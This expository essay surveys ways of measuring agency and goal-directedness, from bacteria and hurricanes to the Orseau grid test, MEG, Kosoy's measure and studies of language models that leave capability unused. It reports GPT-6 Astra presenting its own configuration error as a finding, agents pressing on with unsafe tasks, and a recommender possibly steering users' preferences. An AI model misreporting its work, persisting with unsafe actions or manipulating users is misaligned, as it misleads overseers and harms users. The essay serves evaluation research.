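A candle flame keeps itself going, because its heat sustains its burning, but that is not enough to make it an agent. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes how the philosopher Mark Bickhard distinguishes a flame from a bacterium. The flame maintains itself in only one way and cannot look for better conditions, whereas the bacterium can switch activities as conditions change, for example by tumbling and setting off in a new direction.

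Barandiaran makes the same point about tornadoes, which disappear when the weather changes and can do nothing to survive. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds that such structures consume the conditions they depend on. A storm draws its energy from temperature differences and helps to even them out as it does so.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also expect hurricanes to score low on their measure. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean would make little difference to it after an hour, so its information about its surroundings has little value. However, this result depends on which locations the researcher samples. If they included dry land, scrambling would move some hurricanes there, and those hurricanes would soon die out. The link between hurricanes and warm water could then count as semantic information, even though hurricanes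 don't use it.

Viability alone therefore doesn't reliably exclude storms. Bickhard's requirement works better, because it concerns what the system does when conditions change, but it doesn't draw a sharp line either. Barandiaran accepts that there are intermediate cases, such as supercell thunderstorms, whose distinct parts help to sustain the whole.

### Survival as a competence

A more serious objection is that staying alive takes skill, so viability may only measure success at one task. The toy agent's 22.1 bits are a kind of performance score, since they measure how much its knowledge helps it survive. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) even uses semantic information in its account of intelligence, to help explain which of a system's internal structures matter.

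Enactivists reply that this goal is the system's own. An *E. coli* cell stops existing if it fails to feed itself for long enough, whereas losing a game does not change Stockfish. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

Kolchinsky and Wolpert can't use this reply as easily, because in their method the scientist chooses the measure of viability. They answer that viability, unlike most goals a scientist might assign, is defined for every physical system, and that a system must usually survive to achieve anything else. This is a good reason to use viability as a general measure, but it doesn't show that survival is the system's own goal. A delivery robot also has to keep working to make its deliveries, but its designer chose that goal. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds a problematic ambiguity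 in how supporters of the enactive account define value and norms.

Even if survival is the bacterium's own goal, this sort of agency can't be fully separated from the skill of staying alive, because a bacterium that could not feed itself would soon stop being an agent of any kind. But the skill can be very narrow. *E. coli* only needs to cope with the places where it lives, and it would do badly in nearly all the other environments that universal intelligence covers.

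## A moving shape that may or may not have a goal

It is hard to settle whether survival is a bacterium's own goal, partly because it isn't clear what would count as evidence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to avoid this problem. He argued that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, whatever the system is made of and whether or not it keeps itself alive. MacDermott and colleagues, for instance, count GPS navigation systems as somewhat goal-directed, although these systems have no drive to preserve themselves.

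Researchers have built several measures of agency on Dennett's idea, and these differ in how much competence they demand of an agent.

### Stones, thermostats and Go

Dennett contrasts two ways of predicting a system. In the *physical stance*, we predict its behavior from its make-up and the laws of nature. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this contrast into a test in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device if a rule linking its inputs to its outputs describes it best, and an agent if a goal does.

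A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its parabola directly, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it takes that path rather than another. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does.

Their third example is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. By their test it is an agent rather than a device, even though it doesn't plan and only reacts to the position on the board. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. An untrained copy of the network would have just as many numbers, but no simple goal would predict its moves. Training therefore makes the network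 both more skilful and more agent-like.

### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four fixed balloons. An observer sees the path and judges whether the triangle was reacting to its surroundings or heading for a balloon.

The device explanation covers every rule that picks the next move from the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of four colours). There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion rules. Rules may also sometimes misfire.

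The agent explanation covers only four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the observer works out the best moves from every cell. The triangle makes one of the best moves with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$, its error rate.

The observer doesn't know the rule, the goal or the error rate, so each explanation is a *mixture*, a weighted average over all the possibilities:

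$$M_d = \sum_{d} w_d\,P(y \mid x, d), \qquad M_g = \sum_{u} w_u \int_0^1 P(y \mid x, u, \varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the sequence of moves, $x$ is what the triangle encountered, $d$ is a device rule, $u$ is a goal, and the weights $w$ in each mixture add up to 1. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the triangle is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

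Suppose the triangle takes ten steps along a corridor towards the blue balloon, with only one best move at each step. Averaged over all error rates, the blue goal gives this path a probability of 1/11. The blue goal has a weight of a quarter, so the agent mixture gives the path a probability of 1/44. The device mixture has to infer the rule "keep going" from the path itself, and gives it a probability of about 1/286. The path favours the agent explanation by a factor of only 6.5, because moving in a straight line is also easy to explain as a habit. Turns at the right places would favour the goal more strongly.

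### Six paths

Orseau and colleagues measure how well each mixture explains a path by the negative log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of one over the probability the mixture gives to the path. Lower is better, and a difference of one unit means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
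| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns back for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The odds are nearly 300 million to one that the circling triangle is a device. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" accounts for everything the wall-follower does. It looks a little more purposeful than the circling triangle, as if it were trying to avoid walls, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

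The 66-step path is the most useful for separating agency from competence. On a grid, each step in the wrong direction takes another step to undo, so 30 extra steps mean about 15 wrong moves out of 66. Yet the odds that this triangle is an agent are about 98,000 to one, compared with about 940 to one for the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon. The clumsy path is better evidence of a goal because it is longer and the blue balloon is harder to reach, so a triangle following a simple rule is less likely to end up there.

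For the random path, the test gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. This is a weak result, because neither mixture explains the path well and the device mixture is only the less bad of the two. Assigning each move a probability of a quarter would give a score of 138.6, which is better than either mixture's score.

### How clumsy an agent can be

The ten-step corridor shows roughly how many wrong moves the triangle can make before the blue goal explains its path no better than blind guessing. If nine of its ten moves are the best available, the blue goal scores 7.2. With six, it scores 13.5, barely better than the 13.9 for blind guessing, and with five it scores 14.8, which is worse than guessing. So a triangle that wanted the balloon but got half its moves wrong would look no more like an agent than one with no goal.

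A longer record lowers this floor. Over 100 steps, a triangle that made the best move only 40 times would still fit the goal better than blind guessing. But the floor never drops below one move in four, the rate expected by chance. A system can therefore be quite incompetent and still count as an agent, as long as it beats chance at a goal the observer has thought of. The test is unsuitable for detecting a strong desire in a system that does no better than chance.

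The test also gives the same score to any two triangles that trace the same path, even if they work differently inside. Albantakis found that path-followers with the same success could differ in their internal wiring.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A probability of being an agent is not a degree of agency. After a long enough walk, even a weak tendency to approach balloons would push the probability close to 1. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, works as follows:

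1. Choose which variables count as the system's decisions and which utility function $U$ it might be maximising.
2. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.
3. Use each of these policies to predict what the system does, and keep the one that predicts best.
4. Subtract the score of a uniformly random prediction.

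In symbols, for a policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

where $\Pi_U$ is the set of policies from the second step, $D$ runs over the decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system can take into account when it makes decision $D$, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has.

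Suppose a mouse starts between two places and can tell which one holds cheese. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is a policy that does the same. That prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that goes to the cheese 60 per cent of the time scores only 0.02.

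A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give it a negative score instead, but the unsigned version makes some sense. Always avoiding the cheese takes exactly as much knowledge of its location as always finding it. This mouse performs as badly as possible, but it has the same capability and goal-directedness as the mouse that always succeeds.

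If the goal is unknown, one takes the highest score over a whole class $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

This would suit someone who suspects that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. In larger problems, the class can be a neural network trained until the predictions stop improving. Training may miss the best goal, so the result is a lower bound.

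MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards anything it can't affect. Influence isn't sufficient, though, since a mouse that moves at random affects whether it gets the cheese but scores zero for goal-directedness. They also prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must score at least as high for the nearer outcome, so measuring goal-directedness towards the nearer outcome may be enough to detect a distant goal.

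### Perfect play with less evidence of a goal

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in Cliff World, a small grid where the system has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made more of the system's actions random, its score fell towards zero, whether or not they assumed the goal was known. The system's capability may not have changed, since it could have acted without the added randomness. But MEG depends only on behaviour, so an observer using it could not distinguish this system from an unskilled one.

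In a second experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and computed the optimal policy each time. The policies' goal-directedness scores for the known goal fell as the task got easier, because when many policies do well, success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at anything. This separates goal-directedness from success, although the task changed as well as the policy. When the goal was treated as unknown, the scores stayed high, because the optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set.

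The choice of variables matters even more. In the coin game, always guessing "one" is the uniquely best policy. A player who does this has a goal-directedness score of 1.10 with respect to the payoff, which is the highest possible for a choice between three options. The player's score with respect to how the coins land is zero, because the guess doesn't affect them. A perfect predictor can therefore be fully goal-directed towards its own prediction score and not at all towards the events it predicts.

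At the other extreme, any deterministic system has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. They also warn that the score depends on the situations a system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start leads them into different parts of the world.

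### Kosoy's measure

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy tries to rule out such contrived goals by penalising complicated ones. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her overview of a research programme on the mathematics of agents, includes a measure that gives a policy a high score if it does well at a simple goal and few other policies do as well. In one version, with the system's beliefs held fixed for simplicity, the score is

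$$g(\pi) = \max_U \Big[-\log_2 \Pr\big(V_U(\pi') \ge V_U(\pi)\big) - K(U)\Big]$$

Here $V_U$ is expected utility and $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the utility function. The policy $\pi'$ is drawn at random, with shorter programs more likely, and the probability is the chance that it does at least as well as $\pi$. The full measure also searches over beliefs the system might have and penalises complicated ones.

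Suppose one random policy in a million gets as much cheese as a certain mouse, and describing the goal takes 8 bits. One in a million is about 20 bits, so the mouse scores at least 20 − 8 = 12 bits. The contrived goal "do exactly what this mouse does" is harder for other policies to achieve, but describing it takes about as many bits as describing the mouse's whole policy, so the two terms roughly cancel and the goal contributes almost nothing.

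The score is at most the length of the shortest program for the policy plus a constant. Kosoy therefore interprets it as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the reference machine changes the score by at most a constant, whereas Leike and Hutter showed that such a change can reverse rankings on universal intelligence.

By this definition, agency and intelligence are almost the same thing, and Kosoy earlier called the quantity "goal-directed intelligence". A system that is bad at every simple goal can't score high, however single-mindedly it pursues one. A system that is good at a simple goal can still score low if the goal is easy to achieve. For example, "always guess one" is perfect play in the coin game, but it scores close to zero because such a short program is likely to turn up at random.

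If complexity is measured by program length alone, a program's score can be no higher than its length. A short program would therefore score low even if it pursued a goal very effectively by working through an enormous number of plans. Kosoy expects to replace program length with a measure that fits systems with limited computing power, so her formula is best understood as a first draft.

### A goal for every behaviour

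Simon McGregor, Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, in several papers with different co-authors, study "as-if" agency, or what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, leaving open whether it really is one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system's supposed beliefs and goal together as an imaginary environment with a success signal. They count this description as permissible if the system's behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

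They prove that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial. For example, if success were certain whatever the system did, any behaviour would be optimal. For deterministic systems, they also prove that some imaginary environment makes the system's behaviour the only optimal one. They construct an environment in which any departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. A thrown stone can therefore be described as a perfectly rational agent that believes it can succeed only by following its parabola.

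In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues take their results to cast doubt on whether the kind of method that Orseau and colleagues use can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

That method tests whether a goal explains the path better than a rule does, not whether a suitable goal exists, so the theorem doesn't directly contradict it. But the theorem shows that the method's results depend heavily on which goals are on the list. If the list included "do exactly this", the agent explanation could match any rule with only a small added penalty.

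Conversely, any agent is also a device if the list of rules includes every possible program, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge. One of those programs is a planner that takes a goal and works out the best moves, and describing it adds a fixed penalty to the device explanation. With no restrictions on either list, neither explanation could outscore the other by much more than fixed penalties of this kind, however long the observer watched. The test works on the grid because the observer considers only four goals, and only rules that look one cell ahead.

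Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising rules that take a long time to compute, so describing a planner as a device would incur a large penalty. But the agent explanation incurs no penalty for its planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. This adjustment is reasonable, but the observer chooses it rather than discovering it in the system.

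McGregor and colleagues say their framework lacks a way to rank descriptions, which it needs because explaining a real agent by a belief that it must act exactly as it does will rarely be useful. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on what a system can remember or compute. Such limits already change which behaviours a goal can single out. For example, a driver might need the second of two identical exits but be unable to remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. Without memory, his best strategy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a one-in-four chance of taking the right one.

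### Beliefs in the machinery

We can also narrow the choice by using the system's internal states as well as its behaviour. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assign a belief to each physical state of a machine. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which some facts are hidden.) When the machine receives an input, the belief assigned to its new state must be the old belief updated by Bayes' rule, and the machine's output must be the best action given that belief.

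In the worked example, the machine's whole state is a number between 0 and 1, which one can interpret as its confidence that a hidden variable has a certain value. The machine switches from one action to the other at 0.1188, the point where the best action changes in a decision problem with a known solution.

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as the machine together with such an interpretation. The interpretation doesn't depend on the machine's actual surroundings, so the machine's model of the world can be completely wrong, and an agent could fail at everything it tried. But the definition requires exact updating and optimal actions relative to that model. The definition is therefore much stricter about errors of reasoning than Orseau and colleagues' test, and far more lenient about failure in the world.

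### Four choices the observer makes

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices that the observer makes before measuring. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency, but count adaptation as a separate one. In their view, each of the four requires a choice:

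- **Boundary.** A stick can be part of the person who wields it or part of the world. For a learning program, the boundary could enclose its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the modeller includes.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
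- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of rule counts.

Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work. The case for goals is the most convincing because McGregor and colleagues' theorems support it. The case for boundaries is weaker as an argument about agency specifically, since a different boundary may simply pick out a different system.

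Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which goes further than saying that agency is relative. But they suggest that observers could prefer whichever frame predicts or explains best, as Dennett would. If such a principle works, choosing a frame is no more arbitrary than choosing between two scientific theories.

### With the frame held fixed

If these critics are right, there is no absolute answer to whether the triangle is an agent. But observers who agree on the balloons, the rules and the weights will all calculate 18.0 and 37.5 for the circling path. They can then change the triangle's policy and measure how its agency and competence change, provided they also agree on the tasks used to measure competence.

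Some verdicts also stay the same when the observer's starting opinion changes a lot. Someone who began with odds of a thousand to one that the triangle was a device would be undecided after watching it go straight to the magenta balloon. After the 66-step path, the same person would give odds of nearly a hundred to one that it was an agent. The verdict on the random path depends much more on the starting opinion, because an observer who began with odds of only 12 to one in favour of an agent would end up undecided.

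Changing the list of possible explanations can affect the result more than changing the starting odds. The triangle that turned back for another balloon counts as an agent only if the observer allows for changes of goal. Orseau and colleagues did this by giving the triangle a chance of $1/(t+1)$ of switching goals at step $t$. Without that allowance, the agent explanation scores 92.1 instead of 30.3, and the device explanation wins with a lower score of 64.5.

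An experimenter who suspects that the list is too short can intervene, as with Mr Jones's lawn. Moving the balloon would change the triangle's course if it was seeking the balloon, but not if it was repeating a fixed sequence of turns. The triangle's response doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions may help to separate true goals, which still predict behaviour when conditions change, from spurious ones that only happened to fit.

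Frame-dependence rules out unqualified claims that a capable system has no goals. A system with no measurable goal for one set of outcomes may have the highest possible score for another, so such a claim has to specify which outcomes were considered as possible goals and in which situations the system was observed.

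## Language models that leave part of their capability unused

A lazy expert and a hard-working novice can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which Tom Everitt helped to develop, depends only on behaviour and doesn't separate them. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object that such measures don't distinguish goal-directedness from task performance, which mostly reflects capability. They instead define goal-directedness as how far a system uses its capabilities to pursue the goal in its instructions.

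### The ratio

Their measure places a system's performance on a scale from random behaviour to the best it could do:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the return, or total reward, the system earns with its policy $\pi$. The policy $\pi_0$ chooses actions at random, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the system's level of capability, $c$. The bored guesser in the coin game scores zero because he earns no more than he would by guessing at random.

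Suppose two language models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of five blocks, which are 9.5, 8.5, 7, 6.5 and 6 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest possible tower is 18 cm. The first model measures well enough to reach 18 cm but builds a tower of 16.5 cm, so it scores (16.5 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.5. The second measures so badly that its towers would average only 16 cm at full effort. They do average 16 cm, so it scores (16 − 15)/(16 − 15) = 1, which is higher than the stronger model's score even though the stronger model builds a taller tower.

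A model that deliberately stacked the two shortest blocks would get a negative score. A score above 1 would mean that the testers had underestimated what the model could do. Such underestimates matter most for weak models, because their capability is so close to chance. If the second model could really reach 17 cm, its score would be 0.5 instead of 1.

### Estimating what full effort would achieve

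Nobody observes a model's performance at full effort, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it. They divide a task into subtasks, test the model on each one separately, and simulate a builder that combines the results perfectly. For the two-block tower, the only subtask is estimating a block's height:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, using as many noisy measurements as it likes, and record its error. Do this many times.
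2. Take the true heights of the blocks from one attempt at the tower task.
3. Add to each height an error picked at random from those recorded in step 1.
4. Stack the two blocks that now seem tallest, and note the tower's true height.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times and take the average.

If the errors for the five blocks were −0.3, −0.9, +0.8, +0.1 and −0.2 cm, the 7 cm block would seem taller than the 8.5 cm block, and the simulated builder would make a tower of 16.5 cm. Such errors lower the estimate of what the model can do, so they don't count against its goal-directedness.

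### Eight models and a few blocks

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. A model wrote an action, such as measuring or stacking a block, and the program returned the result. Blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and measurements were typically off by a tenth of the block's height. The models were told that repeated measurements help and were given no limit on them. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

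| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks used to estimate capability |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, and then build the towers | The same three, and building specified towers |
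| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

These tasks are small. Five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways, so a model that kept trying could check them all. To make building harder, the program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

### Unused capability

Several models used their full capability on the cognitive-effort task, but most fell short of it on the other tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest overall. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, but the margin was too small to be certain.

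The models often underperformed because they took too few measurements. All of them measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. Averaging nine readings per block instead of relying on one would reduce the chance of ranking an 8.5 cm block above a 9 cm block from about a third to about a ninth. In one attempt at the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings exceeded 10 cm, the maximum block height. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't take any and built poor towers.

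Taking fewer measurements can reflect efficiency rather than a lack of effort. In another attempt, the same model measured each of four blocks once, measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each, and built the best possible tower. It had no reason to measure the short blocks again. Everitt and colleagues reply that efficiency would justify taking fewer measurements only if the models had then arranged the blocks well, and most didn't. They also base their score on the finished tower, not the number of measurements.

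The plan-and-execute task showed the clearest gap between the models' capability and their use of it. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo built specified towers almost perfectly when that was their only task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on the combined task, but they built about as well there as they did in isolation, so they scored very high on goal-directedness.

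The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. The order was also similar on a test of whether models would rebuild a fallen tower, except among the Gemini models. Capability showed no strong relationship with goal-directedness, but that is weak evidence that they are unrelated. With only eight models, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance, so a moderate link could easily go undetected.

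Everitt and colleagues also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation directly by adding a line to its instructions for the information-gathering task. The line told the model either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The model built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of its estimated capability. This small test comes closest in the study to changing how much of a capability a model uses without changing the capability itself, because the model's weights stayed the same.

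### Lack of effort or lack of skill

The method assumes that small tasks require less motivation than large ones. A model that also makes less than full effort on the subtasks will seem less capable and more goal-directed than it is. If the first model put little effort into measuring, and this reduced its estimated capability from 18 to 16.5 cm, its 16.5 cm tower would get a perfect score.

There is some reason to worry about this, because Everitt and colleagues treat the number of times a model measures a single block as another sign of its goal-directedness, which implies that performance on that subtask depends partly on effort. In one attempt at the subtask, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three measurements, although there was no limit.

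A second assumption is that the model understands how the subtasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best.

A model may understand the approach and still be unable to carry it out, however. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) ranks AI agents' abilities in five levels, based on an analysis of how agents fail. It puts breaking a task into parts and carrying out a plan with several steps at the second level, above the correct use of tools. If combining subtasks is a capability, the simulated builder has a skill that the real model may lack, and the estimate of what the model can do is too high. GPT-4o may have been unable to build and follow a plan at the same time, in which case its low score would reflect limited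 capability rather than a failure to use the capability it had.

Models often do worse as a conversation gets longer. To check whether this explained the results, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task themselves, with some exceptions for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so length can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers were now combining the subtasks, so one would also expect this improvement if the models lacked the skill to combine them.

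The encouragement experiment is the best evidence for a lack of effort. The phrase "Really go for it" helped, even though it contains no advice about how to combine subtasks. It closed only part of the gap, and the rest could come from poor combining or from a motivational problem that one sentence couldn't fix.

Even a model that really isn't trying at the task may still have goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and a model that pursued those aims would measure each block once and move on. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to an animal saving energy. Their ratio covers only the goal in the instructions, so a model pursuing some other goal with all its ability could score close to zero.

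### Newer models, other methods

The eight models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Newer studies use other methods. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to rate their own motivation before and after each task, and compares the ratings with their choices, effort and performance. It measures effort separately from performance because extra effort doesn't always improve the result.

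*Just Do It!?* (2025) found models that pursue goals keenly but not very competently. It tested agents that operate a computer and counted how often they pressed on with a task when they should have stopped, for example because it was unsafe or impossible. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, showed an intention to press on in 84 and 89 per cent of cases but carried it out in only 21 and 18 per cent. A high rate of intention doesn't necessarily indicate a strong drive, since a weak model may press on because it failed to detect the danger.

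### Reading a model's map

Another way to tell whether a failure comes from a lack of skill is to examine how the model seems to represent its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model was given a text picture of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. About 97 per cent of its moves were the best available on 7-by-7 grids, but only 79 per cent were on 15-by-15 grids.

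The researchers then trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts what is in each square of the grid from the activity inside the language model. On 11-by-11 grids, the probe correctly predicted about 76 per cent of squares. Its map was blurred, but on average it put the model's position and the goal less than two steps from their true places.

Next, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, about 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If so, a researcher using a purely behavioural test would mistake a model that pursues the goal competently enough, but with a bad map, for one that is indifferent to the goal.

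The 58 per cent figure probably overstates the effect. On open ground, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would look right even on a map with the goal in a random place. The model's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded map (about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent), which suggests that the probe misses some of the model's information about the grid.

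Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans, using a second probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activity recorded just after the model finished reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Activity from before the reasoning was better for predicting longer plans, and with it the probe got the first five moves all correct 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. However, paths often run straight, so a probe that had only learned to repeat one direction would also beat random guessing.

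To test whether the model uses the decoded map, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. Changing a single layer at the places in the text where the probes had read the map had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, and only at certain other places in the text. So the study found that the map correlates with the model's behaviour, but hasn't yet shown that the map guides it.

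The same model could also be distracted. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Everitt and colleagues' ratio would count this only as a loss of performance, although the model may have been pursuing a different goal.

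### High benchmark scores and unsatisfactory work

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job, and the shortfall can look like unused capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top its index of benchmark results.

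The models that score highest on an index may still lack the skills a particular task needs, because an overall score can hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the previous versions of Astra and Fable, which scored 166 and 164 on the index. Astra had a record score of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If Epoch's work relies on skills that count for little in the index, a model could top the index and still do unsatisfactory work while using all its capability.

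Results on professional tasks are uneven too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, but did badly at software engineering. A general tendency to leave capability unused should have lowered its results in every field, so uneven skill is the more likely explanation.

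In an earlier round in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended tasks that call for judgement, which may simply be harder for them.

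Hong and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. It is hard to tell whether Astra lacked the skill to recognise the mistake or could have recognised it but didn't check. To test this with the method of Everitt and colleagues, researchers would give Astra the same results separately and ask only whether anything was wrong with the set-up. If it usually found the problem, the original failure would count as unused capability.

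## Language-model agents on the web, scored without reference to a goal

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes a score that needs no goal, unlike Everitt and colleagues' ratio, which depends on the goal in a model's instructions. The score measures how much an agent's actions determine what the agent observes later. The paper reports it for language models that played simple games, browsed websites and handled customer-service requests.

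The paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, presents the score as a measure of capability. An earlier project page, *EELMA* (2025), from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, presented the same method as a way to measure an agent's power. Both descriptions can be right only if influence and capability rise and fall together in these agents.

### How skill gets back into the number

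Empowerment proper is a channel capacity, so it doesn't depend on the policy, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Song and colleagues use *effective* empowerment, which replaces the best possible choice of actions with the choices the model really makes:

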